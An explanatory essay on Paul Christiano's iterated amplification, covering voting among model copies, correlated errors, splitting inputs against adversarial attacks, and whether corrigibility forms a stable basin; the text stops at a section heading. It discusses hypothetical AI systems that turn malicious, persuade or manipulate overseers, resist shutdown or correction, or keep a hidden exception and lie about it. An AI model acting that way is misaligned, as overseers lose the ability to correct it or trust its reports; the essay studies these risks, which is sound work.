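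One way around this is to have copies judge an answer without producing their own. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have one copy write an answer and several others vote on whether to accept it. If too few approve, the system tries again with a new answer. They proved that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the system uses more computation, provided that some safe answer is approved more often than every unsafe one. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62 times in 100. With six checkers and at least four approvals required, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. In a second test, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret, and voting cut leaks from 22% to 3.2%. Both tests used old models and a single prompt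 each. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can check their condition against every possible unsafe answer, and a skilled manipulator would look for an exception among the unchecked ones.

Tasks with many steps are harder still. For example, three copies planning a transit network might vote for one copy's proposal to close a depot, which that copy made because it intended to run a tram line through the site. If that copy turns bad in the next step, the other two can't carry on with the plan because they don't know why the depot was closed. The copies would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could follow, and according to Christiano, reliability amplification over long tasks depends on their being able to do this.

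He also assumed that the copies are about equally capable. If a model is a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε, two humans probably can't usefully outvote the superintelligence, because it could persuade them or propose things whose dangers they can't see.

### Inputs on which most copies fail

The formula 3q² treats q as the same for every input. In a comment on Christiano's proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that voting increases the chance of failure on any question where each copy is very likely to fail. If each copy fails 60% of the time on some question, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and a large enough panel fails almost always. Shah concluded that reliability amplification must be aimed at failures that don't depend on the input, such as a copy that turns against H whatever the question. He wondered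 what would cause such failures, since one would expect a particular input to trigger them.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the limit of the failure rate as the number of voters grows, when each vote is either correct or incorrect. The limit is the share of cases in which a copy is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share in which it is equally likely to be either. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on 99% of questions and 90% of the time on the other 1%. Its average failure rate is 1.9%. Three votes cut this to 1.0%, nearly all of it from the hard questions, and adding more voters hardly helps. If the failures were spread evenly across questions, three votes would cut the rate to 0.1%.

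These shared failures can also compound. When most copies get a subquestion wrong, the vote passes the wrong answer to H, and the next model learns the answer H produces from it. The gain for this part of the error is still k, the same as without voting. Voting produces a threshold only for failures that copies don't share, so its benefit depends on how much of the error is shared.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Compared with a single sample, voting over all 64 lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because it rose a great deal on a few questions. Agreement among the samples was not a reliable sign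 that the vote was correct. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the favoured answer was right only 29% of the time.

### How many votes the copies are worth

The measurements most relevant to iterated amplification concern copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up. Fifteen open models, working in teams of up to 30 copies, gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions.

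Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model gave a median error reduction of 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the copies' answers had been as likely to be too high as too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies varied independently around the model's usual answer to each question, but that answer was wrong, and averaging can't remove an error that every copy makes. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models.

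Letting the copies talk didn't help much either. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within teams and left the shared error almost unchanged. This matters for Christiano's scheme because his copies also deliberate before they vote, and a developer could easily mistake their new agreement for accuracy. (The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and estimating is not the same task as spotting a bad proposal.)

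A standard formula converts a correlation ρ between n voters into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.91, thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent voters. The effective number stays below 1/ρ however many voters developers add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right.

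Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single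 model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

The trend holds for recent frontier models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was wrong about 8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong about 1.8% of the time, but it was wrong 6.7% of the time. The three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority did slightly worse than the average judge. Adding weaker open models to a panel of frontier judges made the errors much less correlated, but the larger panel was still less accurate than these three alone.

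If the same ratio held for the subanswers in iterated amplification, a vote would divide the failure probability by about 1.2, while ten calls multiply it by ten. That reduction is far smaller than the threshold requires. The comparison is rough because these experiments measure mistakes about hard questions, while Christiano's proposal concerns copies that turn bad at random. Random corruption might be much less correlated, but nobody has measured how often it occurs.

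### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well on tasks that people can cut into tiny steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

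If a single call is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins by a lead of M votes with probability

$$\frac{p^M}{p^M + (1-p)^M}.$$

With a 1% error rate per call and no voting, a run of a million moves would certainly fail. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of getting every move right, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In the actual run, every move was correct.

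Their method requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, which is the reverse of the case Shah worried about. To reduce shared errors, the system also discarded long or badly formatted answers and sampled again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Resampling removed many of the cases in which the first two votes on a step were both wrong, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

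The puzzle has features that Christiano's scheme needs but often lacks. Every step has a checkable correct answer, the model almost always produces it, and people had already worked out how to split the task. H would have to find steps like these in questions such as which transit line to build.

### Repeated criticism and comparison

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also proved a positive result for cases in which copies can't produce matching answers but can judge each other's, even badly. At each step of a task:

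1. The model proposes N possible next steps. Each is useful with probability at least α.
2. Critics check every proposal m times, and one rejection is enough to remove it. A critic never rejects a useful step and rejects a bad one with probability at least β.
3. A comparator judges each remaining pair r times, with the majority deciding the pair. Shown a useful step and a bad one, it picks the useful one with probability at least ½ + σ.
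4. The system takes the proposal that wins the most pairs.

The probability of a bad choice is then at most

$$(1-\alpha)^N + N^2(1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the chance that no useful step is among the proposals. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a bad step passes the critics and is chosen over a useful one. For a task of L steps, the probability of failure is at most L times the whole expression, even if the steps are not independent.

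The judges can be weak. Take α = 0.5, critics that catch 30% of bad steps, and a comparator that is right 60% of the time. With 10 proposals, 20 checks of each and 301 comparisons per pair, the bound is about 0.12%. This could take nearly 14,000 calls for a single step. (Sunkaraneni and colleagues also cover critics that sometimes reject good steps, in which case too many checks start to do harm.)

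Shah's objection applies again to these assumptions. Repeated judgements of the same pair must err independently, and the comparator must favour the useful step in every situation that can arise. If copies tend to prefer a particular bad plan, σ is negative for that plan and repetition makes it more likely to win. If the model never proposes anything useful in some situations, more proposals don't help there either. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also show that judging a step towards a solution can be an NP-complete problem even when checking the finished solution is easy.

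In their main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight fixes for each of 500 software bugs. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the bugs, and at least one of the eight fixes was right for 79.0%. Using critics and comparators to choose among the eight solved 76.4%. With another model's fixes, giving the comparator access to the program's source code raised its edge σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the possible improvement that it recovered from 24% to 40%. On competition mathematics, selection by comparison reached 71.2%, compared with 58.6% for a majority vote. So recognising a good answer can be a more reliable method than waiting for several attempts to agree. These experiments mostly tested one choice among finished answers, not a long chain of choices, and the model's weights stayed fixed. The theorem therefore supports the amplification half of a round but doesn't change δ.

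### Breaking up dangerous inputs

An input such as a threat, a trick or a very clever argument for sabotaging the work might make any copy of H behave badly. Voting among ten copies that all see this input doesn't help, because all ten would behave badly. A model that imitates H well will have the same weakness.

Christiano measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. Security amplification should multiply this difficulty in every round. If an attack on H takes an hour to find and each round doubles the time, an attack on the system after 20 rounds takes about 120 years to find. Like voting, the method needs a good enough starting point, and it probably can't help if ordinary random inputs already cause failures.

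His proposed method is meta-execution, in which no copy ever sees the whole input. The copies handle it through references, much as a librarian can fetch and sort sealed envelopes without reading the letters. In his example, a model fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose an attacker sends a sentence that contains it:

1. The top copy receives only a message such as "a string with the list of characters [x]", where [x] is a reference it can pass to others.
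2. Other copies divide the string into words. Each word goes to its own copy, which can answer questions about it.
3. Further copies assemble the meaning in the same indirect way: "[x] has the property [y]", where [y] stands for "does not have the property [z]", and [z] stands for "is currently doing [w]".

The system can work out what the sentence asserts even though no copy reads the three words together. It does this without having to identify the phrase as dangerous, which is essential because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders.

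The phrase could still appear in a message that one copy writes to another. But the attacker now has to get a copy to write it instead of typing it directly, and the copies can vary their wording at random to make this harder. If the phrase occasionally appears by chance, voting can correct the resulting errors. None of this would protect a model that failed on a phrase as common as "one more".

The work can be spread over many rounds, so the process need not be as slow as it sounds. In one round, H splits a long message into sentences and gives whole sentences to copies of the model. Those copies learned in an earlier round to handle sentences by splitting them into words.

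Christiano later sketched why this might work in general. He called a question simple if it comes up often when questions are drawn at random from a broad, well-meaning process. A subquestion like "when did [a] happen?" can arise from many larger questions, so it tends to be simpler than any of them. If splitting always leads to simpler questions, and the pieces too small to split are simpler than the simplest attack on H, then no copy encounters an attack. Christiano was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite uncomfortable assuming it for 10³⁰. He also said that this definition of simplicity couldn't be right, so the argument is at most an outline of a proof.

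Splitting inputs also makes the system lose skills that can't be divided among copies, such as translating French. If no copy is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may have to look up every word in a dictionary.

### Arguments that survive every level of scrutiny

Hiding words doesn't protect H from a bad argument, because somebody still has to judge whether it is sound. In meta-execution, the copies would judge each step separately, and H would see a record such as "[x] follows from [a] and [b]" for each one. Ought (2020) tried something similar with human judges. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true from false. Judging the supporting arguments in separate pieces was more accurate and exposed some of the invalid arguments.

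If H is wrongly convinced, then either one of the steps was bad or H misjudged how the steps fit together. A bad step can go through the same process again, in smaller pieces. Misjudging how the steps fit together is more troubling. Christiano described a possible obstruction in which an argument convinces H, an abstract record of H's evaluation also convinces H, so does a record of that second evaluation, and so on without end.

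Such an argument would be a fixed point of the scrutiny, because another round of security amplification would leave it as effective as before. Attacking the system could therefore never become harder than finding such an argument. In the doubling example, if an attacker could find one in a year, security would stop improving after about 13 rounds.

Christiano wasn't sure that this would be a failure. He found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and he thought that an argument that survives every level of scrutiny may be convincing for good reasons. That is reassuring only if H's standards of evidence are sound, because H's blind spots affect every level of scrutiny.

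He suggested further defences for intuitions that nobody can break into smaller steps. The copies could ask a question in many randomly varied forms, compare the responses, and treat a sudden strong reaction as one piece of evidence rather than the final answer. These defences would catch a reaction that depends on odd details of the wording, but not an error that H makes in every version.

Even if all this worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that come from H. Training can introduce new ones, which developers would have to find by other means, such as informed oversight and worst-case training. In a note he later added to his proposal, Christiano wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution alone clearly can't work. Some time after that, a reader searched LessWrong for both terms and found one passing mention in three years.

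## How corrigibility is meant to correct drift between rounds

Voting and splitting are meant for plainly bad answers and do little about a slow shift in what the model aims at. If a transit planner cares slightly less about waiting time than H does, its plans will look fine to every copy, and the next model will learn from them. Christiano's protection against this kind of drift is corrigibility, as he argued in *Corrigibility* (2017). He used the word for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix it if they didn't, stay informed about what it does, clarify what they want and keep control of their resources. Others often used it more narrowly, for behaviour such as respecting an off switch.

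### The argument, step by step

1. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If those are a distorted version of H's, the successor inherits the distortion and may add more.
2. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share H's preferences, even though its own picture of them is partly wrong.
3. An agent with only a rough picture of H's preferences still knows that H would want the picture to get better.
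4. The agent therefore helps H to find and remove the distortion, and its successor starts out closer to H.
5. This works from every starting point at which the agent is corrigible, so a whole neighbourhood of starting points leads to the same place. Only an error large enough to break corrigibility takes an agent out of it.

Christiano compared the pessimistic view of alignment to walking on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He thought corrigible systems would be more like walking along the bottom of a ravine. He acknowledged that this comparison is simplified, because some small changes to a mind would still send it off course. Developers would have to design agents whose likely successors stay corrigible.

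Step 3 gives the model a reason to correct errors but not the information it needs to correct them. A planner may know that H would want its estimate of waiting time improved without knowing whether the estimate is too high or too low, so it still has to ask. In iterated amplification, the model also has less influence over its successor than the argument suggests, because developers build the successor. A_n affects A_{n+1} mainly through its answers to H's subquestions. For example, when a corrigible A_n compares two tram lines, it might include a note that it guessed how much H minds waiting. H could then correct the guess before it enters the training data.

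### A toy model of the correction

Let x_n be the distance between the preferences A_n acts on and H's own. Suppose each round corrects a share c of that distance and adds a new error δ, which here is a shift in aims and not a wrong answer:

$$x_{n+1} = (1-c)\,x_n + \delta.$$

This toy model isn't Christiano's. It is the single-number recursion from the first section, with a gain of 1 − c. Starting from no distance at all, with δ = 0.01:

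| Round | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.185 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Later | grows without limit | settles at 0.2 | settles at 0.05 | settles at 0.02 |

Christiano expected corrigible systems to become aligned eventually. In this model, a positive c is not enough for that, because the distance settles at δ/c, which reaches zero only if δ does. But he also expected more capable systems to predict H better, which would reduce δ over time.

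Suppose the model stays corrigible only while x is below 0.5, and all correction stops beyond that point. With c = 0.2, x settles at 0.05, and a single round would have to add more than 0.46, or 46 times the usual slip, to break corrigibility. The model recovers from smaller errors, so if one pushes x to 0.3, x is back to about 0.08 ten rounds later. With c = 0, the usual slips add up to 0.5 in 50 rounds, and no single round looks worse than the others.

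This is why Christiano could treat failures as discrete events. In earlier writing he had wanted each round to preserve the property of being "benign", meaning roughly that an agent optimises in line with H's preferences. But a model that is slightly wrong about those preferences is slightly less than benign, and after many rounds it's hard to say what the process has preserved. The same model can still be fully corrigible. So the induction carries corrigibility instead:

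- A_0 is corrigible.
- If A_n is corrigible, then H working with copies of A_n is corrigible too.
- If that system is corrigible, distillation produces a corrigible A_{n+1}.

Voting also relies on each copy being either good or bad. If each round has a 0.1% chance of breaking corrigibility, the chance that it breaks within 20 rounds is about 2%, regardless of how many small slips occur.

The second line of the induction is the hardest to support. Christiano accepted that the values of a group of copies may drift as amplification makes the group more powerful, but he expected the group to keep managing the drift as long as it stayed corrigible. Whether it can keep up depends on how much amplification magnifies the distance. Let that factor be a, so that

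$$x_{n+1} = (1-c)\,a\,x_n + \delta.$$

With c = 0.2 and a = 1.2, the gain is 0.96 and the distance settles at 0.25, five times its earlier level. With a = 1.25, the gain is exactly 1 and new errors accumulate as if there were no correction. If amplification doubles the distance, each round has to correct more than half of it to keep it from growing without limit. A value of a above 1 is plausible, because an H who picks the best of a thousand plans tends to pick one that the copies overrate.

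Christiano gave no estimate of c or a and called his account "not at all formal". The correction rate may also fall over time. Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that testing and repair quickly remove the visible flaws and then stop making progress. Suppose each round adds 0.01 of new error, a tenth of which is invisible to everyone. With c = 0.2, the visible error settles at 0.045, while the invisible error grows by 0.001 a round and reaches the same size after 45 rounds.

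### Why the agent should follow short-term preferences

The argument needs agents that stay corrigible while they are still wrong about H. Christiano expected this of act-based agents, which follow the overseer's short-term preferences. His earlier Arbital piece, *Act based agents*, covers agents that take the action the user would most approve of, imitate what the user would tell them to do, or learn what the user would prefer them to do next. A person's short-term preferences include being able to correct the agent. So an act-based agent turns off when H presses the button simply because H wants it to. It doesn't need a special mechanism or a delicate balance of incentives.

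The alternative is an agent that shares H's long-term values and accepts correction only because this serves them. Suppose two transit planners undervalue waiting time by the same amount. The first tries to create the network that is best by its own estimate of H's values. When H starts to change that estimate, the planner predicts a network that is worse by its current estimate, so it has a reason to stop H. The second planner asks what H would want it to do now. Its estimate is just as wrong, but it needs very little understanding of people to predict that H wants to make the change. In the toy model, the first planner's c can drop to zero or below as soon as x is above zero, while the second planner's c stays positive over a wide range of x.

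Christiano makes the same objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent is unsure of the human's goal and treats the human's behaviour as evidence about it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, which explains this family of methods, gives an example in which the AI's goal is whatever an envelope specifies. The AI starts making paperclips and stops when someone tells it that the envelope doesn't call for them. But the agent has to infer values from what people say and do, and its method of inference will be at least slightly wrong. Christiano argued that once its conclusions differ from those H would reach on reflection, the agent and H become adversaries in the same way as before.

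His case for act-based agents depends on some predictions about people being easy to make. He thought that judging whether a described plan would mislead H is much easier than inventing a good deception, so a system able to deceive H should also be able to tell that H would object. In the Arbital piece, he described the right behaviour as surrounded by a huge crater of good-enough behaviours, such as asking the user what to do, that all lead to the same place in the long run.

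According to Christiano's comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to predict H might learn a rule such as "H approves of whatever maximises expected utility", with a slightly wrong notion of utility, and that following this rule could lead it to kill the users. Christiano replied that this would be an absurdly bad prediction of what H approves, and that the dispute is about how hard it would be for a non-human system to notice the error. Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought predicted approval would drop sharply for harmful actions that resemble those people take, but that an agent searching widely for the best-scoring action would still find strange ones that score well by mistake.

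Both objections matter for whether the rounds settle at all, because nothing pulls back a model that starts outside the crater. Carey's objection is the harder one to answer in the case of iterated amplification, since Christiano prefers to distil by maximising approval. Christiano also limited his claim to inputs like those in training, and relied on adversarial training, a kind of worst-case training, for unfamiliar inputs.

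### Whose short-term preferences, and how well informed

A short-term preference can be the result of long reflection. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's plan, collected misreadings of it in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019). When Christiano wrote about a person's preferences, he usually meant what the person would want after thinking for a long time with good help, not what they would say if asked now. A commenter on the list illustrated this with AlphaZero playing chess. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its network ranks highest without a search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search.

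An act-based agent can misjudge what H would want on reflection. It may know that H wants to be able to switch it off today, wrongly conclude that a wiser H wouldn't, and resist. So following short-term preferences can make an agent corrigible but doesn't guarantee it. Wei Dai also considered it misleading to call such a system corrigible to its user, because it would serve a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and perhaps the government, and would probably not let the user change most things about it.

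Act-based agents also have only as much foresight as the person they serve. Christiano thought this was part of what makes them robust, but a shortsighted H gets a shortsighted assistant. H can be slower than the AI, for example by taking a few days to evaluate a decision the AI makes in seconds, but H can't understand much less than the AI does. Amplification is supposed to close this gap in understanding.

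Steven Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification would work well, but he defends its act-based idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). An agent that maximises the approval it will receive gains by manipulating the person who gives that approval. If the person instead evaluates the plan as they are now, before any manipulation, "brainwash the human" gets a low score.

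Byrnes lists two problems that the researcher Abram Demski raised earlier. First, nobody can inspect billions of plans, so a learned stand-in has to judge them, and its judgements may differ from the person's. Second, the stand-in can't evaluate ideas that the person has never heard of. Iterated amplification already has the first problem, because it uses a learned stand-in for H.

In *MONA*, a training method that draws on Christiano's approval-directed agents, approval comes from an evaluator who rates how good an action seems for the future without checking what it leads to. Training gives the agent no reason to plan ahead, so all its foresight comes from the evaluator. The evaluator can still spend thousands of hours on the rating or run a forecasting exercise.

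### An overseer whose own values are distorted

The toy model measures the distance from H. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai asks what happens if H is wrong too. H and the AI together form an agent that may hold a distorted version of H's true values. H might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, or prefer advisers who agree with H and avoid arguments against H's moral beliefs. Or H might not know which exotic experiences are safe, or how to handle messages an AI optimised to persuade.

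This objection concerns the point the rounds converge to and doesn't affect the argument that they converge. With c = 0.2, the model still settles 0.05 from H's present preferences. But if those preferences are 0.3 from H's true values, the model ends up between 0.25 and 0.35 from the true values, and a perfect copy of H's present preferences would be 0.3 away.

Wei Dai argues that we can call the outcome safe only if we assume a second basin around H's true values, into which H and the AI fall together. But if that basin exists, it would also correct small errors in an AI that tries to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over that approach.

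Demski replied that there probably is a broad basin for people who are careful enough, though it is thin in some directions and thick in others. Being careful could mean building a system that works out values roughly as people do and checks its reasoning against its current best idea of what a mistake is. If it starts close enough to sound reasoning, it may remove mistakes faster than it makes them, again giving a gain below 1. Such a system would be corrigible to what human values would become after more philosophy, rather than to anyone's present opinions.

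Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, because at most about three people were working full-time on these questions in connection with AI risk. Without more work, the outcome would depend on the basin happening to be wide in every direction.

Another commenter thought bad values were an existential problem only if they became permanent. He or she saw corrigibility as a way to keep open the question of which values are right, whereas a value-learning AI might lock in its best guess. Wei Dai wasn't convinced, arguing that an H who avoids counterarguments could lock in bad values even with a perfectly corrigible AI. With a value-learning AI, he thought, people might be able to inspect what it had learned about such habits and be alarmed enough to act.

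The most direct defence of Christiano in that discussion came from a commenter who compared two chains of AI systems. In one, each system copies the values of the system before it, so errors accumulate. In the other, every system tries to work out what the same human overseers want. The commenter thought that a powerful enough AI could tell what its overseers deeply want, and that it would be strange for every system in the chain to make the same mistake about them.

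The anchoring result for repeated distillation supports the contrast between the two chains. The claim about shared mistakes is much weaker. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of one model tend to err together, and successive models trained on one another's answers could easily share a misreading of H.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets three conditions for a basin around human values:

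- The AI must be willing to change its goals, and must stay willing after repeated changes.
- It must care what people want.
- Repeated updates must make net progress without leaving the basin on the way.

The essay argues that sufficiently capable AI systems that are close to aligned would meet these conditions. It grants that the second condition already requires a roughly aligned AI. The third restates what a proof of convergence would have to show.

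"True values" may also not be well defined. One commenter knew of no way to identify them except as whatever careful reflection converges to, so without a basin of attraction there are no true values to drift away from. Another expected several stable outcomes. Over generations, people shape the AI and the AI shapes the society people grow up in, so a series of steps that everyone approves of at the time could lead to an outcome we would reject now, perhaps with good reason.

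### Help that can't avoid influence

Armstrong doubts that corrigibility can be separated from the problem of working out what people value. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he gives the example of a valet whose ageing billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The employer won't have time to look through all the albums. Putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top would be manipulation, and a representative selection would be better.

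But suppose the employer claims to care only about kindness, and the valet knows that the employer also values flattery. Should the valet coax him into admitting it? If the employer is growing senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is wrong about what he was like then, which version of him should the valet keep in control? And if the employer wants to give the money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, any explanation the valet gives will shape what he comes to value.

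Developers could train an AI to avoid tricks, threats and slanted information. Armstrong thinks this would be pointless if the AI could talk anyone into anything during a pleasant hour of conversation. Developers would then have to judge the AI by the outcome, comparing what the person now believes and values with what they ideally should, which requires knowing human values. An AI with that knowledge could act on it directly, so corrigibility would add little. Armstrong still sees a use for weaker forms of corrigibility as "training wheels" while people work out what to aim for.

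Christiano replied that H can ask about the AI's aims instead of its methods or results. H asks, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI answers that it is trying to make H believe something, H objects and the AI changes course. If it hides its purpose, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency unless it constructs an elaborate set of lies. He hoped this would separate corrigible systems from incorrigible ones, with no borderline cases.

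Armstrong thought the test was better than earlier definitions but pointed out that true answers can mislead. A manipulative valet could truthfully say that he was helping his employer write the will as well as he could. The test also doesn't settle how to teach someone about charities. Another commenter suggested that this depends on motive. Steering the billionaire towards charities with low overheads is helpful if the AI does it because he is frugal, but not if it does it because such charities are easier to evaluate.

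Armstrong's objection, like the question about a distorted H, concerns where the rounds lead. The gap between model and overseer can close even if nobody can tell whether the overseer's new opinions are right.

### When the overseer moves too

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked whether the AI should be corrigible to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. An AI that follows the current user could honestly present a biased selection of moral arguments, convince the user of something false, and have no reason to undo the change. The AI's own actions can therefore move the basin. Christiano answered that the AI must be corrigible to the current user, because otherwise there is no basin. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they would want, and to leave them no worse off than if they had reflected without it.

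Wei Dai replied that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, and that small errors about this could compound. This worry does concern whether the process settles.

To add this to the toy model, suppose each round still corrects 20% of the distance, but H also moves 5% of the way towards the model, and new errors always point in the same direction. The gap now shrinks by 25% a round before the new error, so it settles at 0.04 instead of 0.05. By that measure the AI has become more faithful, but H and the model keep moving in the same direction by 0.002 a round. H is about 0.09 from its starting point after 50 rounds and 0.19 after 100. A developer who tracked only the gap would miss this drift and think the process had converged.

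In the idealised scheme, the human overseer H never changes, so H's judgement can't drift. A real overseer spends months reading the model's answers, which could shift their judgement. Developers could limit this drift by bringing in people who haven't worked with the model, or by comparing H's present judgements with ones recorded before the first round, though H may also have changed for good reasons.

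Christiano regarded these as real problems but less urgent than alignment. He suspected that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Wei Dai was asking for an AI at least as competent at philosophy as at persuasion, which is a weaker requirement than never making a moral mistake. Christiano agreed that AI may be relatively better at tasks with quick feedback, which moral questions rarely provide.

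## Whether corrigibility itself survives many rounds

The toy model of correction assumes that each round removes a fixed share c of the distance between the model's aims and H's. But c depends on how corrigible the model is, which can change with every round of training. If training weakens the model's disposition to accept correction, the model also becomes less disposed to report that change.

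### A million directions of drift

Steven Byrnes argued in an online discussion with Rohin Shah and others that a model can drift away from corrigibility in a huge number of directions. For corrigibility to be a stable fixed point, something must correct drift in every one of them. Suppose there are a million directions, and the correction in each works with probability 99.9999%, independently of the others. Then the probability that all of them work is only about 37%.

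Shah thought this argument proved too much, since it would show equally well that AI systems can't stay risky. A long list of claims isn't improbable if one reason covers them all. For example, a single proof shows that 1 + 1 isn't 3, 4 or any other number above 2. Another participant pointed out that the same reasoning would rule out valleys, because the ground has to rise in many directions at once. Valleys exist because the same geological process shapes all the slopes. This participant also expected likely updates to fall in relatively few directions, since most possible changes to a mind are bad. Local stability would then be much less rare than the count of a million suggests.

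Byrnes meant the count as a challenge to name the common cause. Training a model to reduce a measured error pushes that error down, however many directions there are. He would accept the basin argument if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and trained on that measurement. But a corrigible model and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons and get the same score. The pull towards corrigibility therefore has to come from the model, which must understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to steer towards it. A single change in training could weaken all three. No one has proved that the model would catch every such change.

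Byrnes gave an example of a change that might get through. A corrigible AI studies its supervisor and learns how much she loves her best friend. It comes to care about the friend too, and resolves to obey the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend. The exception will probably never matter, so the AI looks more than 99.9% corrigible. But if the supervisor tries to remove the exception, the AI has a reason to stop her.

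Shah replied that an intelligent agent chooses how it changes, much as people choose how to handle a glass. Most ways of handling one would break it, he said, yet most of the glasses in his house are intact. He expected agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they became more capable. Byrnes was more concerned that an AI might become dangerous before it learned to keep its goals from drifting. He also pointed out that nobody knows what an idea will do to their values until they have had it, and by then they may not want to change back.

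I find Shah's reply convincing for changes a model deliberately makes to itself. But in iterated amplification, developers and the training algorithm make most of the changes, and A_n can't inspect A_{n+1} before it exists. One of Byrnes's suggested remedies, saving an early version of a mind and waking it from time to time to veto later changes, fits the scheme better. H already has this role because H doesn't change from round to round, but the models H has to judge become harder to understand.

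### A probe that stops listening

Another participant compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe listens and can reprogram itself, they can fix almost anything, including an awkward choice of programming language. Similarly, if an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can politely ask it to drop that condition. But if the engineers upload instructions that don't work, the probe may ignore every later signal.

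Byrnes agreed that most faults would be as easy to fix as the politeness rule. The exception for the supervisor's friend is different, because an AI asked to remove it might keep it and lie. How serious a fault is therefore depends on whether the supervisor can still correct the AI, which may have little to do with how large the fault looks.

We can add this to the toy model by letting corrigibility repair itself. Let v be its strength, from 0 to 1, and let each round of training remove an amount u. Repair takes both a model that is willing to help and some damage to work on, so suppose it equals 0.4v(1 − v):

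$$v_{n+1} = v_n + 0.4\,v_n(1 - v_n) - u.$$

The 0.4 is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on it:

| Loss per round (u) | Settles at | Collapses if it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.064 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.084 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.096 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.1 | Nowhere | Any level |

A model that has settled can lose almost three quarters of its corrigibility in one accident and still recover when u = 0.064, but only a third when u = 0.096. If the loss per round is slightly larger than that, the basin disappears. Corrigibility can therefore repair itself, as Christiano hoped, and still fail to survive if training does too much damage.

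### Testing on a lake for a storm at sea

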